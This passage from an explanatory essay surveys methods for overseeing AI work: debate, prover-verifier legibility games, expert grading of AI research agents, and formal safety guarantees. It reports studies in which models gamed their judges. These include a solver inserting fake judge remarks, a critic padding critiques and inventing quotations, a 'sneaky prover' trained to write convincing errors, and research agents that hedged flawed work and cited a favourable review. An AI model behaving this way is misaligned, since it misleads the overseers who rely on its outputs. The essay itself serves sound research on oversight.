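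Reuse depends on whether anybody wants the result. The Riemann hypothesis has many known consequences, so a misstated version would probably cause trouble quickly. An obscure theorem from the October release may have no users, and then nobody will find its mistakes through reuse. Software has an advantage here because people run it. Even so, the students who judged programs for Wen and colleagues typically wrote only two or three simple tests for each one, and a wrong program can pass such tests.

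### Too many claims

Suppose that each of the 722 October manuscripts needs two readers for 40 hours each. Those inputs are illustrative, and the hours may be too few, since Granville once spent weeks on a single paper. The total is

$$722\times 2\times 40=57{,}760\ \text{hours},$$

which is about 32 working years at 1,800 hours a year. If Lean's checks made it unnecessary to read the other 162 manuscripts, the remaining 560 would still take 44,800 hours, or about 25 years.

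Mathematicians could read one batch of 722 manuscripts if 1,444 of them each spent a week on it. But each manuscript needs readers who know its subject, and an AI system could produce another 722 before they had finished. Mathematicians would then have little time to read papers by people.

Other fields already have more work to review. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a journal whose submissions rose by 42 percent after ChatGPT's release. Much of the increase came from manuscripts that showed signs of heavy AI use. Submissions to CHI, a conference on how people use computers, rose from 3,182 in 2023 to 6,730 in 2026, according to *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026). AI is not the only cause of such growth, since submissions to the machine learning conference NeurIPS grew by 40 percent in 2020, two years before ChatGPT.

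*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that AAAI-26, another large AI conference, gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review in addition to the human ones. The same system reviewed every paper, so any blind spot it had would have affected the whole conference.

Programmers face the same problem with code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) draws on interviews with 24 people and a survey of 2,590 at a large software company. Those who used AI to review code did not report less difficulty keeping up with the changes waiting for review. The tools may still help, because the people with the most to review may be the most likely to use them. The developers found it more useful when the company gave them time and resources for review, when authors dealt with problems before asking for a review, and when reviewers concentrated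 on what mattered most. Increasingly that meant a change's design and purpose, which a reviewer can't judge from the code alone.

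## Can AI work be overseen by argument, explanation and expert agreement?

AI systems now produce more work than experts can read, including answers to questions the experts could not have answered themselves. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to judge such work. Two AI systems of equal ability argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker AI system decides which answer is right. The judge only has to recognise a good objection when a debater makes one, not find the answer herself, much as the members of Artin's seminar could check Shianghao Wang's counterexample although nobody else had thought of it. The hope is that the honest debater has the easier job, because a false claim has a flaw somewhere that an opponent can point to.

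### Two debaters and a judge

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, staged debates about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, each with three turns of up to 100 words. A judge chose between a true and a false statement, read the debate and chose again. By design, about half of the judges began with a mistaken view of the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. For comparison, other judges heard from a single AI adviser, which argued for one of the statements whether or not it was true.

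| Who judged, and how | Right before (%) | Right after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| People, after a single adviser | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| People, on a related question after a debate | 50.6 | 58.4 |
| Groups of people, by weighted vote | 45.8 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3 | 79.0 |

Debate helped people, while the single adviser did not. But people were choosing between two statements, so guessing afresh would also have raised their accuracy from 41.3 to about 50 percent. Carro and colleagues say the benefit carried over to related questions, but their own statistical test gives no evidence that this gain was more than chance. The results for AI judges were mixed, and adding more judges did not significantly improve a group's accuracy. When the AI judges on a panel were all alike and discussed the case,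 a minority with the right answer switched more often than a minority with the wrong answer. The reverse was true in mixed panels.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps an AI judge. One model wrote a program or solved a logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. They scored the judge on how well it recognised both right and wrong solutions. Adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points out of 100 in three of five pairings of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. It made no difference in the other two.

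The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and if the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. In the two pairings without a gain, the judges checked much less once a critic had spoken. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but the explanation is plausible, because a critic that names an input on which a program fails gives the judge something to test. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference.

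### Training by debate

A judge's verdicts can also serve as rewards for training a model. The danger is reward hacking, in which the model learns to win the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, compared two ways of training a Google model on competition-style mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback.)

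In the ordinary version, the model plays Alice, who writes a solution, and the judge votes on it eight times. If six votes are in her favour, she gets a reward of 0.75. In the debate version, the same model also plays Bob, who criticises Alice's solution before the vote and gets the rest of the reward, 0.25 in this example.

Without Bob, Alice learned to insert remarks that posed as the judge's own or as a critic's. About 90 percent of her solutions did this by the time training was 30 percent complete. Her rewards kept rising while her answers got worse. With Bob, the judge went on telling right answers from wrong ones for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without Bob and 77.3 percent for a model trained on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed

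$$\frac{74.7-72.6}{77.3-72.6}\approx 45\%$$

of the gap. Kenton and colleagues think the stability matters more than the extra two points. Where nobody knows the right answers, nobody can see when a model has started to get worse and stop the training there.

Bob hacked the judge too. In early trials he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit him to 150 words or fewer, and they think debate training will probably lead to judge-hacking unless such rules restrict the players. Under that limit, a critic of Deolalikar's paper would have struggled to explain why his logic was too weak. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob began inventing quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply made up for much of the judge's weakness, although rebuttals had made no difference in Elasky and colleagues'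 experiments, which did not involve training.

The judge had to decide only whether Alice's final answer was right, and a model can reach a right answer by bad reasoning. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that debate can separate valid proofs from invalid ones. Long arguments also allow what researchers call obfuscation, in which a debater makes a persuasive case whose flaw nobody can find. Something similar happened in the dispute over a homotopy group. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen and others proposed a form of debate meant to reduce this risk, but Elasky and colleagues did not test it.

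### Writing for a weaker reader

Computer scientists have studied since the 1980s how a weak verifier can check the claims of a powerful prover. Suppose a colour-blind man holds two balls that look identical to him, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. He puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, his friend always knows, but if they don't, she can only guess. Her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, so 20 correct answers in a row give him good evidence that the colours differ, even though he cannot see the difference.

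This theory assumes that the verifier performs every check exactly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) objects that a person reviewing an AI system's work may misjudge even a prescribed check. If the man misremembers 5 percent of the time whether he swapped the balls, an honest friend's chance of passing all 20 rounds is only 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. If he instead requires at least 15 right answers out of 20, an honest friend passes more than 99.9 percent of the time, and one who is guessing passes about 2 percent of the time. But this works only if his errors are random. If he usually remembers swapping the balls, whatever he did, a dishonest friend can improve his chances by saying "swapped" every time, much as Bob exploited the judge's preference for length.

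Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to train a model to solve school arithmetic problems in a way that a weaker reader can check, a property they call legibility. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers, it solved each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible, though its answers were still right. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

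The remedy was a game in several rounds. Each round begins by training a small verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones. A larger model, the prover, then plays two roles. As the "helpful" prover it tries to write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and as the "sneaky" prover it tries to write incorrect ones that do. The next verifier trains on solutions from both roles, so it learns to resist the tricks that fooled the last one. The prover's reward is

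$$R=\begin{cases}c\,h\,s & \text{if } s>0,\\ -1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here s is how far the verifier's score for the solution is above the average, c is 1 for a correct solution and −1 for an incorrect one, and h is 1 for the helpful role and −1 for the sneaky one. An incorrect solution that scores 0.8 above average therefore gives the sneaky prover a reward of 0.8 and the helpful prover a reward of −0.8.

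Over the rounds, the verifiers became harder to fool. People checked the helpful prover's solutions more quickly and more accurately, although nobody had trained the model on human judgements. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as they had been before training, and many more of them were correct. The prover was still less accurate than a model trained only to be correct, at about 60 percent against 80. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax.

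The sneaky prover improved as well. Its mistakes became subtler, and people caught fewer of them, though this finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws. A single model plays both roles under different instructions, so training it to be legible in this way also trains it to write convincing errors. The method also depends on the verifier's size. Verifiers with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well, but one ten times smaller made training unstable, and one as large as the prover led to strong but illegible solutions. It is unclear where a human reader would fall on this scale.

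Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid the legibility tax by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution for the verifier without changing the answer. On a test of school arithmetic, this system was right 56.9 percent of the time, about as often as the solver alone, while a model that had to be both correct and legible was right 22.3 percent of the time. The models were small and old, and Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

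The translator only has to keep the solver's answer and can reach it by a different argument, as OpenAI's Lean code did for the Navier–Stokes theorem. This may not matter to a reader who wants to know whether the answer is right, but it could mislead one who wants to know how the solver found it.

### When the authors grade the agents

Kirchner's and Kim's methods need problems with known answers, which research questions seldom have, so researchers rely on expert readers instead. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents this way in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two papers that other researchers had submitted to the AI conference NeurIPS but not yet made public. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days to work and $3,000 to spend on the model, plus computers for experiments. The researchers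 who had written the two papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model is receiving data unlike the data it was built for. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault without help. But the persona paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other paper 1, and the graders were confident in both rejections.

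Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper on detection, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model and, when they failed, concluded that no such signal could work. He compared this to "proof by example". David Africa called the persona paper "dense and heavily hedged". The agent that wrote it had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five.

Each agent could also ask for reviews from a second AI system that saw only the finished paper. Over some fifteen rounds of revision, this reviewer never accepted a draft, and it found many of the faults that the human experts later found. But it listed them alongside minor complaints, and the agents treated all the criticisms alike, adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have started again. An outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict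 in their final reports.

Kirgis and colleagues point out that the AI reviewer may reject everything, which the test can't rule out because neither paper deserved acceptance. The human graders may also have been inclined to reject the papers, since they knew that an AI system had written them and they had already chosen their own approaches to the same questions. But their objections were specific, and the team released the reviews and most of the agents' records so that others could judge. Repeating one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced similar failures. Two questions are a very small sample, and the team plans further tests with newer models.

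The graders could judge the work in such detail because they had spent months on the same questions. That makes the method a good test of AI systems but limits its use for oversight, where people want AI to answer questions that nobody has answered. An expert would then have to judge the paper without that preparation, as an ordinary referee does.

### Guarantees and the missing specification

A proof could in principle replace much of this judgement, as a Lean check does in mathematics. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes AI systems with a quantitative safety guarantee. A safety specification states what must not happen, and a world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A verifier shows that the system meets the specification in that world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

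Consider a program that controls an insulin pump. The specification might be that the patient's blood sugar never falls below a certain level, and the world model would describe how insulin, food and exercise change it. A proof about the program would be only as good as this description:

$$P(\text{harm})\le P(\text{harm, if the model is right})+P(\text{the model is wrong}).$$

Suppose the verifier proves that the first term on the right is at most one in a million. If there is a 1 percent chance that the world model leaves out something important, the total bound is still about 1 percent, and more proof would not improve it.

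The proposal does not require a complete world model. Where developers are unsure of an effect, they can assume the worst. For instance, the pump's designers could assume that the patient might start running at any moment. But a pump built on that assumption would give too little insulin to someone sitting at a desk, which is also dangerous.

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules on which to base proofs. Even with those rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that some proposals would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since nobody knows what much of the RNA in the human body does.

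Defenders of formal methods reply that past difficulties are a poor guide because AI systems will become much better at mathematics. Alpöge's proof shows that they were right about the mathematics. But people can't learn what unexplained RNA does just by getting a better prover. Mathematicians formalizing the Riemann hypothesis could agree on a one-line statement, but nobody has a comparable statement of what it means for an AI system to do no serious harm.

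In 2024 the British research agency ARIA began a programme that, according to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, set out to show that advanced AI could be economically useful in safety-critical fields. Late in 2025 the agency dropped one planned line of work as originally conceived and expanded its work on tools for mathematical assurance, which ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says it will apply to cybersecurity. ARIA (2025) explains this choice by saying that AI may change society soon and that people get results faster in information technology than in other fields. Verification also already has a record of success in software, where engineers can write specifications most easily. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours verified software but does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

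### Work that no program can check

Much of the work people would like to hand to AI systems has no formal statement. Suppose an AI system writes a memo advising a government to license large AI training runs. A lawyer can check the memo's claims about existing law, and an analyst can recount the companies the rule would cover. Nobody can yet check its forecast that few of those companies will move abroad. How much economic growth to give up for safety is a question for the government and its voters.

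Debate should help most with the law and the number of companies, because a critic can name an overlooked statute and the judge can read it. A critic of the forecast can offer only a different forecast, and the judge may choose whichever sounds better. Kenton and colleagues warn that plausible arguments may be much harder to tell from sound ones in fields like this. People could track how often a system's forecasts came true, as they do for human forecasters, but a forecast about where companies will move takes years to test.

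Finding one hidden goal refutes the claim that a model has none, but failing to find one proves little, and Nguyen objected to the agent's paper for this reason. A mathematician can sometimes prove that there is no counterexample, but a reader of a safety paper usually has to judge how well the researchers looked. The agents in that study were worst at judging when a question had been properly tested.

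Some of the checking in such fields can still be mechanical. The agents supplied a single script that reproduced all their results, so a reader could confirm the figures by running it and spend her time judging whether the experiments were the right ones. The seL4 team divided the work between computer and people in a similar way.

Legibility training could apply to this kind of work only indirectly. Developers would have to train a model on problems with known answers and hope that it also writes checkable explanations for other problems. Kirchner and colleagues raise this possibility but do not test it. The skill the sneaky prover learned might carry over just as well.

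A person can be required to answer for AI work even without a formal checker. Tao, DeMillo and Lipton all recommend something like this for mathematics. A minister could ask an adviser to defend an AI-written memo, starting with the evidence for its forecast about companies moving abroad. The adviser might defend a bad forecast fluently, but she would at least have a reason to look for its weak points before the meeting.
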